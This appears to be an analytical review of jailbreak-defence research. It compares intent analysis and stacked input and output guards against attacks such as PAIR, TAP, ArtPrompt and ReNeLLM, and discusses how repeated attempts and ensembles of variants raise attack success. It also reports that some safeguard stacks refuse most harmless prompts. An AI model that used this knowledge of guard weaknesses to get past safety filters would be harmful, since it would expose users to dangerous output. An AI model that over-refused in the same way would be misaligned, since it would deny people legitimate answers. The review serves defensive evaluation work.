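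A lenient judge could also make IA look more effective than it is. Without IA, GPT-4o may often answer a disguised request with vague, safe advice, as Zhuang and colleagues say the upgraded model does, and their judge may count that as a jailbreak. With IA, the same model might refuse outright, which the judge would correctly count as a failed attack. The ASR would fall although neither answer was harmful. This could have inflated the drops for CipherChat, DeepInception and FuzzLLM, but nobody can tell by how much without reading the answers. The results for ReNeLLM, FlipAttack and ArtPrompt don't depend on this judge, although the GPT models that scored them have their own faults.

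The paper reports no results for plain requests with intent analysis switched on. Testing these would have taken little extra work and would show how much of the layer's effect does not depend on the request being disguised.

### Fresh searches and old prompts

The results for PAIR and TAP also depend on whether the attacks searched for new prompts with IA on or only replayed prompts saved from the run without it. Zhuang and colleagues don't report which they did.

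One full run of the competing attacks over the four benchmarks reportedly took about 938 hours, 720 of them for TAP. A tester with a limited budget therefore has a reason to replay saved prompts instead of rerunning the attacks. For fixed disguises such as DeepInception, this makes little difference to the test.

### An older target

GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared. *aiXamine* (2026), an automated evaluation of many models, scores robustness to jailbreaks out of 100, where higher is safer. GPT-4o scores 51 overall, GPT-5 scores 90 and Claude 4.5 scores 98. Against a model like Claude 4.5, most of the attacks in Zhuang and colleagues' study would probably seldom succeed even without IA, and a retained share calculated from a handful of successes would mean almost nothing.

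*aiXamine* also casts doubt on the PAIR results. It gives GPT-4o a score of 5 against PAIR, which implies that the attack nearly always worked, whereas Zhuang and colleagues reported success on 19% to 31% of goals. The two teams presumably ran PAIR differently. If Zhuang and colleagues ran a weak version, the low retained shares for PAIR measure IA's effect on that version.

### Results on other models

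Two later studies included IA among the defences they tested. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with AdvBench goals, using GPT-5 mini as the judge and checking its verdicts by hand. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* used the 100 JailbreakBench goals on Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4.1 mini and the same Llama model. Its judge, GPT-4.1, rated answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

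The table gives the ASR in percent without and with IA, followed by the retained share. A dash means the study didn't run that attack on that model.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B (AdvBench) | Llama 3.1 8B (JailbreakBench) | Qwen2.5 7B (JailbreakBench) | GPT-4.1 mini (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 42 → 0 (0%) | 49 → 0 (0%) | 63 → 0 (0%) | 86 → 0 (0%) |
| Cipher attack | 40 → 0 (0%) | – | – | – |
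| AutoDAN | 76 → 0 (0%) | – | – | – |
| CodeChameleon | 62 → 16 (26%) | – | – | – |
| TAP | 40 → 16 (40%) | – | – | – |
| PAIR | 22 → 4 (18%) | 88 → 32 (36%) | 99 → 89 (90%) | 98 → 60 (61%) |
| Adaptive | – | 90 → 17 (19%) | 99 → 92 (93%) | 63 → 48 (76%) |

DeepInception failed completely on all three models with IA on. In the original IA experiments, IA also reduced its success rate to zero on most models, so there is good evidence that IA defeats this particular template. These results cast some doubt on the 33% success rate that Zhuang and colleagues measured on HarmBench, although neither later study used HarmBench goals. Some of those successes may have been harmless answers that their judge classified as harmful.

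The result for ciphers also held up, with the rate falling from 40% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B. Mia and colleagues' rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that they used 50 goals. If so, the true rate with IA could be as high as about 6%, which would still be a large reduction.

The studies disagree on PAIR. On the same 100 JailbreakBench goals, adding IA left PAIR with 13% of its original success rate against GPT-4o in Zhuang and colleagues' test, but 61% against GPT-4.1 mini in the later one. The models and judges differ, but so does the strength of the attack. Without IA, PAIR succeeded on 30% of goals in the first test and 98% in the second. The two Llama columns show the same pattern, with PAIR keeping 18% of its success rate where it started at 22%, and 36% where it started at 88%. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* concludes that IA fails when the attacker has a large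 enough budget. The figures are compatible with that, but the study didn't vary the budget while keeping everything else fixed.

The choice of target model made at least as much difference. Adaptive, which this study ran as a search instead of a fixed prompt, kept 19% of its success on Llama and 93% on Qwen. IA asks the target model to analyse the prompt's intention, so a model that does this badly gets little protection. In this study, the analysis often missed the harm hidden in the prompt, and the model then complied despite the reminder to be safe.

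The strict cut-off for ASR also overstates how much IA reduces harm. PAIR's ASR on Llama fell from 88% to 32%, but the average harmfulness score fell only from 9.4 to 7.0 out of 10, so many answers must have dropped just below 10 without becoming harmless.

Some of the research teams had something to gain from these comparisons. Zhuang and colleagues were promoting an attack that gets past IA, and *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* proposes a rival defence that outperforms it. Mia and colleagues surveyed defences without proposing their own, so they had less reason to favour any result. In their tests, IA cut the average ASR across nine attacks from 34% to 4.2%.

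None of these studies tested IA against jailbreaks on a leading model of 2026. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini from 2025. Mia and colleagues tested IA on a newer small model, Qwen3.5 4B, but the results are for plain harmful requests, which succeeded 3.7% of the time without IA and 2.6% with it. Neither study repeated FlipAttack, ArtPrompt or ReNeLLM with IA, so the results for the two most durable attacks and the one whose success rate fell furthest all come from Zhuang and colleagues' single test of GPT-4o.

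ReNeLLM's collapse under IA doesn't show that the attack is fragile in general. Luo and Han tested it on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 against an input filter they label PG. If a goal counts as broken when any attempt succeeds, ReNeLLM broke 91% of goals on Vicuna and 95% on GPT-3.5 without the filter, and 94% and 96% with it. The same filter cut Adaptive's success rate from 100% to zero on both models. In the later IA experiments, Adaptive kept most of its success on two of the three models. IA and this filter therefore seem to have nearly opposite strengths, although the comparison is limited because the tests used different models.

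### Whether any added text would do

Turning IA on adds instructions to the conversation, and almost any added instructions can change how a model responds to a jailbreak. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this with system prompts unrelated to safety. They prepared each jailbreak against the model in its default state, then sent it unchanged after giving the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted.

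One of these personalities raised the success rate of a search-based attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, while another lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. Across seven models and three attacks, 18 of the 21 combinations had at least one personality that made the jailbreaks more successful. Plain harmful requests failed in every condition, so the prompts hadn't completely disabled the models' safety training.

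Some of the benefit attributed to IA against AutoDAN may come from disturbing a finely tuned attack. Mia and colleagues found that IA cut AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to zero on the same Llama model, but a personality prompt that never mentioned safety cut it to 2%. AutoDAN tunes its text to one model in one situation, and changing the situation may be enough to break it. The 2% was the lowest of five results, so a randomly chosen personality prompt would probably do less.

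Which personalities were safe followed no consistent pattern. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious personality raised the search-based attack's success rate by 56 percentage points but left AutoDAN's unchanged. Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts of the kind users share with each other. In one setting where 14% of jailbreaks succeeded by default, these prompts changed the success rate by −10 to +50 percentage points.

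A two-way comparison can't separate the effect of analysing intent from the effect of adding text, but adding a third condition could. The tester would keep IA's two passes and replace its instructions with neutral ones of similar length, for instance asking the model first to describe the message's writing style and then to reply. If the ASR falls as far with the neutral version as with IA, the intent analysis contributed nothing measurable. Zhang and colleagues came close to this test when they gave their method wrong intentions and the ASR stayed below 10%, but they kept the safety reminder in place.

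A company that deploys intent analysis will usually have its own system prompt, which gives the assistant a name, a role and a tone. A retained share measured without that prompt may not hold in the product, so the tester should run all three conditions with the product's system prompt.

IA may also lower ASR by making the model more cautious. In Mia and colleagues' experiment, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless but risky-sounding questions from 8% to 32.4%. A model that refuses four times as many harmless questions will also refuse more jailbreaks, whether or not it has identified their intent. Sending the same templates with harmless goals inside would help test this explanation. If IA blocks those too, it is reacting to the template, and the low ASR is weak evidence that it can find the intent.

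## Counting repeated attempts and combined attacks

An attacker who is refused can usually try again, and may need only one success. A moderation layer that stops nearly every attempt can therefore still fail on many goals. Luo and Han ran the Adaptive attack against Vicuna-7B while WildGuard checked the answers. Only 6.2% of single attempts succeeded, but with 15 attempts per goal, the attack succeeded on 24% of the goals.

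### Four ways to count

Both figures are attack success rates (ASRs). In the formulas below, |D| is the number of harmful goals, d is one goal, n is one of N attempts, and v is one of several variants of the attack. I equals 1 if the judge counts the attempt as a success and 0 otherwise. "Max" equals 1 if any of the attempts it covers succeeded.

The average ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed:

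average ASR = Σ_d Σ_n I(d,n) ÷ (|D| × N)

Any-of-N success is the share of goals that the attack breaks at least once in N attempts:

any-of-N ASR = Σ_d max_n I(d,n) ÷ |D|

Success over variants, or ensemble ASR, is the share of goals that at least one variant breaks:

ensemble ASR = Σ_d max_v I(d,v) ÷ |D|

CASCADE, the framework that Luo and Han built for their comparison, combines any-of-N and ensemble success under a fixed query budget:

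budgeted ASR = Σ_d max_(n,v) I(d,n,v) ÷ |D|

A budget of 36 prompts per goal allows 12 tries per variant for an attack with three variants, and six tries per variant for an attack with six.

Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of two goals, and five of the ten attempts succeed, for an average ASR of 50%. Any-of-5 success is also 50% if all five successes are on one goal, but 100% if each goal has at least one. The average measures how much harmful output gets through, while any-of-N success measures how many goals a persistent attacker can reach.

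Luo and Han also report the success rate for a single pass through each attack, but the number of prompts in a pass varies widely between attacks. One pass of GPTFuzzer could use the whole budget of 80 prompts per goal, while one pass of ReNeLLM used at most 20. Averaged over six target models, GPTFuzzer succeeded slightly more often on a single pass (49.2% against 48.3%). When both attacks could use 80 prompts, ReNeLLM reached 76.2% and GPTFuzzer stayed at 49.2%.

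Papers don't always make clear which rate they report. Zhuang and colleagues describe theirs as the proportion of successful attacks "over all attempts", but their formula divides by the number of goals, and their attack could try each goal up to five times. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the released code often leaves out the calculation. They warn that readers usually can't correct this unless the researchers kept very detailed records. A tester who saves the result of every attempt can calculate all four rates later.

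### A worked example

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent and every goal has the same odds, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so:

any-of-N ASR = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Adaptive succeeded on 11.93% of single attempts against Claude Sonnet 4. With 15 attempts, the formula predicts success on 1 − 0.8807¹⁵, or about 85%, of goals, but in Luo and Han's experiment the attack succeeded on 44%. The table compares predicted and measured results for Adaptive and for plain requests.

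| Attack and target | Single attempts | Predicted within 15 | Actual within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.93% | 85% | 44% |
| Adaptive, GPT-4o | 4.53% | 50% | 9% |
| Plain request, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.20% | 39% | 5% |
| Plain request, GPT-4o | 4.60% | 51% | 7% |

The formula fails because some goals are easier to break than others, and repeated attempts mostly succeeded on the same easy goals. Fifteen attempts at each of 100 goals make 1,500 attempts, so the 11.93% on Claude Sonnet 4 corresponds to 179 successes. These fell on only 44 goals, an average of about four each. On GPT-4o, Adaptive succeeded 68 times on nine goals, an average of about 7.6 each.

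The 56 unbroken goals on Claude Sonnet 4 may still be breakable with more attempts. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, 15 attempts will all fail 86% of the time, so a test of this size can't distinguish very hard goals from impossible ones.

The average ASR can also stay the same while the distribution of successes across goals changes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to two Llama 2 models under many different generation settings. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% under most of them, but any-of-49 success varied considerably. Under some settings, attempts occasionally succeeded on many goals where they had almost never succeeded before, but succeeded less often on others. The average therefore barely changed, even though an attacker with 49 attempts could reach many more goals.

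### How success grows with more attempts

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why success across a benchmark grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the odds for any one goal would suggest. If every attempt at a goal has the same chance of success, the probability that the goal remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a benchmark, however, the easy goals break early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

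A simple case shows the difference. Suppose the goals' odds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average is 50%. The expected share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

After nine attempts, 10% of the goals remain unbroken. If every goal had odds of exactly 50%, only 0.2% would remain.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined data from an earlier study of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench goals. Most of the models followed a power law:

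−log(any-of-k ASR) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for the model and the type of attack. When attackers have achieved most goals, the left side is close to the share not yet achieved. If b were 0.5, halving that share would take four times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this pattern appears only when enough goals have odds of success close to zero, and that the number of such goals determines b.

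Llama 3 8B was the exception, with attack success rising faster than a power law. The attacks achieved every goal on that model within the allowed number of attempts, so no very hard goals remained to slow the rise.

With repeated attempts, the success rate of Luo and Han's plain requests grew quickly on Vicuna-7B and slowly on GPT-4o. On Vicuna-7B, 42% of goals were unbroken after 5 attempts, 17% after 15, 6% after 36 and 2% after 80. If all goals had had equal odds of being broken, only about 0.3% would have remained after 15 attempts. On GPT-4o, 93% of goals were unbroken after 5 attempts and 89% after 80, so repetition alone helped very little.

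Testers can use the distribution of odds to estimate the success rate with a larger budget of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates of individual goals and use it to calculate how the overall rate grows, instead of extending the overall trend. On artificial data with a known answer, their estimates of b had about a tenth of the usual method's error. Testers still have to guess how the odds are distributed among goals that never broke, and the method assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of attacks such as PAIR that learn from each refusal.

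### What repetition does to the retained share

Repeated attempts can make a moderation layer look much weaker, even when the attack has the same budget with and without the layer. The table shows how three guards performed on Vicuna-7B in Luo and Han's tests, with the retained share calculated from their results. Each cell gives the ASR without the guard, then with it. For Adaptive, one pass is a single prompt.

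| Guard | Attack | One pass | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | Adaptive | 83.3% → 1.5% (2%) | 100% → 6% (6%) |
| WildGuard on answers | Adaptive | 83.3% → 6.2% (7%) | 100% → 24% (24%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts | Adaptive | 83.3% → 10.2% (12%) | 100% → 18% (18%) |
| WildGuard on answers | SequentialBreak | 51.7% → 15.5% (30%) | 100% → 65% (65%) |
| WildGuard on prompts | ReNeLLM | 59.8% → 25.0% (42%) | 91% → 60% (66%) |

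The retained share rises with more attempts in every row. Without a guard, Adaptive and SequentialBreak succeed on every goal within the budget, so further attempts can raise only the success rate with the guard on. A retained share therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts.

The counting method also changes which guard looks better against Adaptive. WildGuard let through fewer single attempts than gpt-oss-safeguard, but when the attack had 15 tries, it succeeded on more goals against WildGuard. This is probably because WildGuard checked answers, while gpt-oss-safeguard checked prompts. Adaptive repeats the same prompt for a given goal, so an input guard will probably give the same verdict each time. The target model writes a new answer on each attempt, which gives an output guard another chance to miss a harmful one.

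The numbers fit this explanation. Attacks that got past gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 18 goals, an average of 8.5 times each, while those that got past WildGuard succeeded on 24 goals, about four times each. The ranking didn't reverse on GPT-3.5, where gpt-oss-safeguard did worse on both counts, but the successful attacks against it were again more concentrated.

Intent analysis (IA) probably behaves more like the output guard here. The target model may describe the user's intention differently each time, unless the developer has removed the randomness from its replies. An analysis that catches the harmful goal on one attempt could therefore miss it on the next. Running IA only once on each goal can't show how often this happens.

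### Baselines and judging errors

Counting an attack as successful if any of N attempts works can make a jailbreak method look more effective than it is, because repetition alone raises the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests 50 times on Llama 2 7B, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, allowing about 50 attempts for each. The best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. That study's baseline was only 31% because it sent each plain request once. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of the apparent advantage over plain requests could have come from the extra attempts.

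Mistakes by the judge also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attempts as successes. If its errors are independent, a goal that never truly breaks has a 26% chance of being recorded as broken after 15 attempts, and a 64% chance after 50. A judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so this chance may grow more slowly. A person should still read at least one supposed success for every goal that the judge marks as broken.

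Any-of-N success also assumes that the attacker can recognise the one good answer among many bad ones. This may be a small obstacle, since the ASR fell only modestly when Chouldechova and colleagues had a separate model choose the most promising answer before the judge scored it. But that model and the judge were trained in the same way. A non-expert choosing between plausible sets of instructions might do much worse.

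### Does ArtPrompt survive because it tries several disguises?

ArtPrompt kept 80% to 93% of its success under IA. It tries several strategies for each goal and needs only one to work, and Zhuang and colleagues suggest that IA "may overlook" some of them.

This suggestion combines two possible advantages for an attacker. The first is a gap in IA's coverage, since IA might recognise one disguise and miss another, so an attacker who tries both could get through even if neither always works alone. The second is the number of attempts. Several tries give an attack more chances than one, even if IA handles all the disguises equally well.

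If every goal has similar odds, the counting advantage alone seems too small to explain why ArtPrompt's success fell so little under IA. On AdvBench, it fell from 61.9% to 57.7%. Under the equal-odds formula, each try must have kept at least 89% of its original chance of success, however many tries there were. On JAMBench, each try must have kept at least 78%. IA would therefore have barely weakened the individual disguises.

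But goals rarely have equal odds, and unequal odds can hide a large effect. Suppose 38 of 100 goals are immune and each try at the other 62 succeeds 90% of the time. With six tries, the attack breaks practically all 62. Now suppose IA cuts the success rate of each try to 30%. The attack still breaks about 55 goals because it has six chances at each. The retained share is 88%, close to ArtPrompt's actual result, although IA has stopped two-thirds of the tries that would have succeeded.

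The results for other attacks suggest that extra attempts don't fully explain why ArtPrompt survived. PAIR could make up to 90 attempts per goal and still lost most of its success under IA. FlipAttack survived almost as well as ArtPrompt, and Zhuang and colleagues don't attribute its survival to using several strategies. Neither comparison is conclusive, because these attacks differ from ArtPrompt in much more than the number of attempts.

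A direct test would compare sending different variants with repeating a single variant, using the same number of attempts. For example, the tester would send six variants once each, then send each variant six times by itself. The tester would do this with IA on and off, and save the result for every variant and goal.

The results for each variant would show whether IA catches some disguises and misses others. If IA reduces every variant's success rate by about the same proportion, there is little evidence that any one of them exploits a particular gap. If IA stops five variants almost completely and barely affects the sixth, the ensemble still succeeds because of the sixth, and trying the other five adds almost nothing.

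The tester should also check whether different variants break the same goals. If two variants each break 30 of 100 goals with IA on, together they could break anywhere from 30 to 60. A high total could mean that the variants exploit different gaps, but it also partly reflects chance, since two runs of one variant won't break exactly the same goals. The repeated runs show how much chance adds. If two runs of one variant break 35 goals together, and one run each of two variants breaks 55, then switching variants broke 20 more goals than repeating one.

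Variety may help on the bare model too, because different disguises can get past different parts of its safety training. If variety helps more with IA on than with it off, that would be evidence of a gap in IA's coverage. Zhuang and colleagues don't report results for ArtPrompt's individual strategies, so their figures can't show whether this happened.

### Trying many attacks and merging them

Jailbreak research has long used any-of-many counting, in which a prompt counts as a success if any of several attacks works on it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reported that their attacks together succeeded on all 32 of the developers' safety-test prompts, though no single attack necessarily worked on every prompt. Counting this way fits their definition of an attacker, who can see how the model responds to one version of a request before choosing another. They also set the models to vary their answers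 as little as possible, so the result reflects the variety of the attacks more than luck from repeated attempts.

In their 2024 work on AutoJailbreak, Lu and colleagues merged parts of existing attacks into two new ones, rather than running several attacks and counting a success if any of them worked. One drew on PAIR, TAP and similar revision methods, and the other on AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and similar evolutionary methods.

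On GPT-4, the merged revision attack succeeded on 80.2% of 96 harmful goals, while PAIR succeeded on 28.1% and TAP on 30.2%. Even if PAIR and TAP had succeeded on different goals with no overlap, together they would have covered only 58.3%. The merged attack therefore succeeded on at least 21 goals where both of the others failed, which shows that merging attacks can achieve more than running them separately.

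The improvement may not have come from the merging, though. Against this target, Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the prompts for PAIR and TAP but GPT-4 for the merged attack. The only like-for-like comparison is the one with GPT-3.5 as the target, where they used GPT-3.5 to write the prompts for all three attacks. There the merged attack succeeded on 14.6% of goals, the same as TAP and slightly less than PAIR's 18.8%.

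The merged attack also did worse than both PAIR and TAP on Vicuna and Mistral. The paper says it trailed the best attack by only 4.2 and 6.2 points on the models where it didn't win, but the paper's table shows a gap of almost 20 points on Mistral.

Lu and colleagues also tested both merged attacks against IA. The table gives the ASR without IA, the ASR with IA, and the retained share.

| Target model | Merged revision attack | Merged evolutionary attack |
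|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.2% → 25.0% (31%) | 65.6% → 0% (0%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.6% → 1.0% (7%) | 91.7% → 4.2% (5%) |
| Llama 3 | 52.1% → 0% (0%) | 40.0% → 0% (0%) |
| Qwen | 45.8% → 5.2% (11%) | 99.0% → 82.3% (83%) |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 16.7% (38%) | 99.0% → 49.0% (49%) |
| Vicuna | 21.9% → 13.5% (62%) | 99.0% → 83.3% (84%) |

Merging attacks didn't reliably defeat IA. The evolutionary attack kept more than 80% of its success on Vicuna and Qwen but none on GPT-4 or Llama 3. This fits the earlier evidence that IA depends heavily on the model that performs it. The exact rates are less certain, because Lu and colleagues chose a judge that detected only 65% of real successes when they checked it on TAP's results.

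An attacker could also run both merged attacks and keep whichever worked. Lu and colleagues don't report which goals each attack broke, so we can only bound the combined rate. On Mistral with IA, it would be between 49.0%, if one attack broke only goals that the other also broke, and 65.7%, if they broke no goals in common.

### What a defender can do about repeated attempts

Any-of-N tests usually let the attacker keep trying without consequences. A real provider can limit the number of attempts, review an account's prompts together or apply stricter filters after repeated flags. Luo and Han cite the risk of detection as one reason to fix a query budget, but their tests don't measure how well a provider would detect an attacker.

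Rate limits are the simplest response to repeated attempts. Zhuang and colleagues mention that Google's strict limits slowed their experiments, but a delay doesn't stop a patient attacker. A limit on total attempts helps more when each attempt has a small chance of success than when the goal is easy and attackers succeed on the first or second try.

Password systems have for years used a similar defence, locking an account after too many wrong passwords. *Passlab* (2020), which describes a security tool for defenders, discusses these policies and looks for the largest number of guesses that keeps an attacker's chance of success below a chosen threshold. It also notes that an attacker can deliberately enter wrong passwords to lock out the real user. Chatbot accounts are less exposed to this, since someone normally has to log in before sending a prompt. But a moderation layer can flag harmless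 prompts, so a count of flagged prompts is less reliable evidence than a count of wrong passwords.

Suppose that each attempt independently has a 6% chance of success and triggers a flag if it fails. An attacker who can make 15 attempts has about a 60% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account at the third flag, the chance falls to about 17%. But if the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, an innocent user who sends 200 of them has about a one-in-three chance of reaching three flags and losing the account. Stricter filtering after repeated flags is gentler than closing the account, but it makes further false alarms more likely.

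Reviewing an account's prompts together could help detect a request that is disguised in several ways. One prompt in an unusual format may look innocent, but ten that hide the same request in different ways are much more suspicious. IA could in principle contribute, because a provider could compare the intentions it identifies for each prompt. The provider would have to add a step that saves these intentions and decides which are harmful.

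Account-level defences are weaker when attackers spread their attempts over many accounts. If 1,000 people each copy a published template and try it once, no account shows a suspicious pattern, but the provider still faces 1,000 attempts. Detecting them would require comparing prompts across users, which raises privacy concerns.

Public evidence on how well these measures work is scarce. An outside tester can't easily study filters that a provider tightens partway through an experiment, so Luo and Han suggest that future researchers use providers' own red-teaming programmes, where these allow control over the safety settings. A tester with that access could run the same sequence of attempts with the account-level measures on and off. Each whole sequence would then count as one test, and the results should include how many attempts the attacker made before the first success and how many flags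 the account had by then.

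## Combining guards and measuring the cost to ordinary users

Developers often run several guards at once, because a template that gets past one may fail against another. Usually any guard can block a prompt or an answer, so an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Harmless prompts also have to pass every guard, so adding one never reduces the number of harmless prompts blocked. A new guard improves protection only if it catches attacks that the others miss.

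### When a second guard helps

Suppose that two guards each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same attack 4% of the time (20% × 20%). If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 20%, and the second guard adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two guards that see the same prompts:

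share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each guard misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero when the misses are unrelated. If both guards miss 20% and ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 4% + 0.5 × 16%, or 12%. Advice to stack guards often assumes that different designs make unrelated mistakes, but Alotaibi and Ahmed say that nobody had measured this for language-model safeguards.

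### Three input guards together

Luo and Han tested guards separately and in combination. They calculated the percentage fall in attack success rate (ASR) for each of five selected attacks, then averaged it across the attacks and two target models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. They measured the effect on ordinary users as the relative change in AlpacaEval win rate on three newer models, so a change of −10% would take a win rate of 80% down to 72%.

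| Input guards | Average ASR reduction | Utility change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| All three | 94.2% | −9.9% |

All three guards together reduced the win rate hardly more than WildGuard alone, while stopping many more attacks.

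Used separately, the three guards reduced the attacks' success to 46.0%, 29.9% and 20.1% of its original level. If their misses were unrelated, combining the guards would leave 2.8%, the product of those figures. The measured combination left 5.8%, about twice as much, which seems to suggest that the guards miss some of the same attacks.

But the averages hide large differences between attacks. Prompt Guard 2, for example, stopped Adaptive but not ReNeLLM. Repeating the multiplication for each attack and model, then averaging the results, predicts a reduction of only 89%. The measured reduction of 94.2% is therefore larger than it would be if the guards' misses were unrelated.

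Neither prediction is reliable, because the success rates cover the full query budget rather than single prompts. If one guard misses only the tenth prompt for a goal and another misses only the fortieth, each fails on that goal when used alone, but together they block both prompts. A tester has to compare the guards' results on each prompt to find out whether they miss the same attacks.

Success rates for single attempts allow a cleaner comparison. On Vicuna, Adaptive succeeded on 83.3% of attempts without a guard, 1.5% with Llama Guard 3 checking the answers and 6.2% with WildGuard checking them. If the two guards' misses were unrelated, about 0.1% of attempts would succeed with both in place, but 0.7% did (11 of 1,500). Their misses probably overlap, although some of the apparent overlap may come from cases where the judge wrongly labels a harmless answer as a jailbreak, which makes both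 guards appear to have missed an attack.

### Results for each attack

The table shows the percentage of goals that each attack broke on Vicuna within its full query budget.

| Guards | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93 | 94 | 100 | 91 |
| Prompt Guard 2 on prompts | 0 | 60 | 0 | 57 | 94 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts | 18 | 18 | 17 | 26 | 62 |
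| WildGuard on prompts | 0 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 60 |
| All three on prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts | 0 | 16 | 0 | 19 | 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on answers | 4 | 7 | 2 | 56 | 11 |
| The previous two pairs together | 3 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 4 |

The pair that checked prompts worked much better against SequentialBreak, and the pair that checked answers worked much better against ReNeLLM. Using both pairs kept most of the strength of each. A tester who used only one of these attacks would have concluded that one pair was nearly unnecessary.

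A guard that looks useless on its own can also help when combined with others. ReNeLLM succeeded on 94% of goals when the only guard was a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text. Adding the filter to the three input guards cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 16% to 10%. The filter probably blocks some of ReNeLLM's prompts, but an attacker with 80 tries can get around it when it is the only guard.

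The Adaptive attack succeeded on no goals against the pair of input guards, but on three after Luo and Han added output guards. This is hard to explain, because adding a guard that only blocks can't let more attacks through. The published rates may therefore be off by a few percentage points.

Input modification was the weakest stage. A safety reminder cut the average ASR by 18.1% and the win rate by 6.7%. The best combination of input modifications cut them by 30.5% and 13.9%, respectively. Luo and Han didn't test intent analysis (IA), so their results don't show how much it would add to a set of guards.

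### Combinations across stages

Luo and Han recommend three combinations, depending on whether the developer cares most about security, preserving ordinary answers or saving memory. The strongest checks prompts with Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, adds a safety reminder, and checks answers with Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. The second leaves out the reminder and GuardReasoner. The smallest uses only Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, both on prompts.

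They chose these combinations using the older models, then tried them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 HarmBench goals. They also counted how many of 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest test set each combination rejected.

| Measure | Strongest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR reduction, older models | 97.4% | 94.6% | 86.7% |
| ASR reduction, GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
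| ASR reduction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% | 96.1% | 84.8% |
| XSTest prompts blocked, GPT-5.4-mini | 7.6% | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| XSTest prompts blocked, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.0% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Added delay | 2.16 s | 0.48 s | −0.02 s |
| Size of the added models (parameters) | 43.1 billion | 35.1 billion | 7.1 billion |

The smallest combination slightly reduced the average delay, as Input Check did in the original tests of IA.

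The protection transferred well on average, but the averages can mislead. On GPT-5.4-mini, DSN succeeded on only four goals without a defence and on one with the middle combination, a 75% reduction. That one success lowered the five-attack average by five percentage points. The middle combination let through 3 successes in total and the smallest let through 44, yet their average reductions were similar, at 92.3% and 90.4%.

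The smallest combination was weakest against ReNeLLM, which still succeeded for 57% of goals on Gemini, compared with 92% without a defence. A developer who saw only the average reduction of 84.8% would miss this. The strongest combination stopped ReNeLLM completely on both models, but SequentialBreak still succeeded for 16.5% of goals on Gemini.

### When stacking adds more cost than protection

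Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna-7B with seven safeguards: two text filters, two classifiers that read the model's activations, a safety prompt, a method that alters copies of the prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The attack searched for prompts that would get past whichever safeguard was in place, so this test is harder than Luo and Han's.

The attack succeeded on 74% of attempts without a defence, 3% with the guard model alone and 2% with all seven safeguards. The other six safeguards together let 57% of attempts succeed, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. None of the four pairs tested did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

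The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful goals, while Vicuna alone refused 8. When tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts in total. The other 23 refusals appeared only when the safeguards ran together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to the safety prompt and the altered copies changing what the model wrote. On OR-Bench's harmless questions, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

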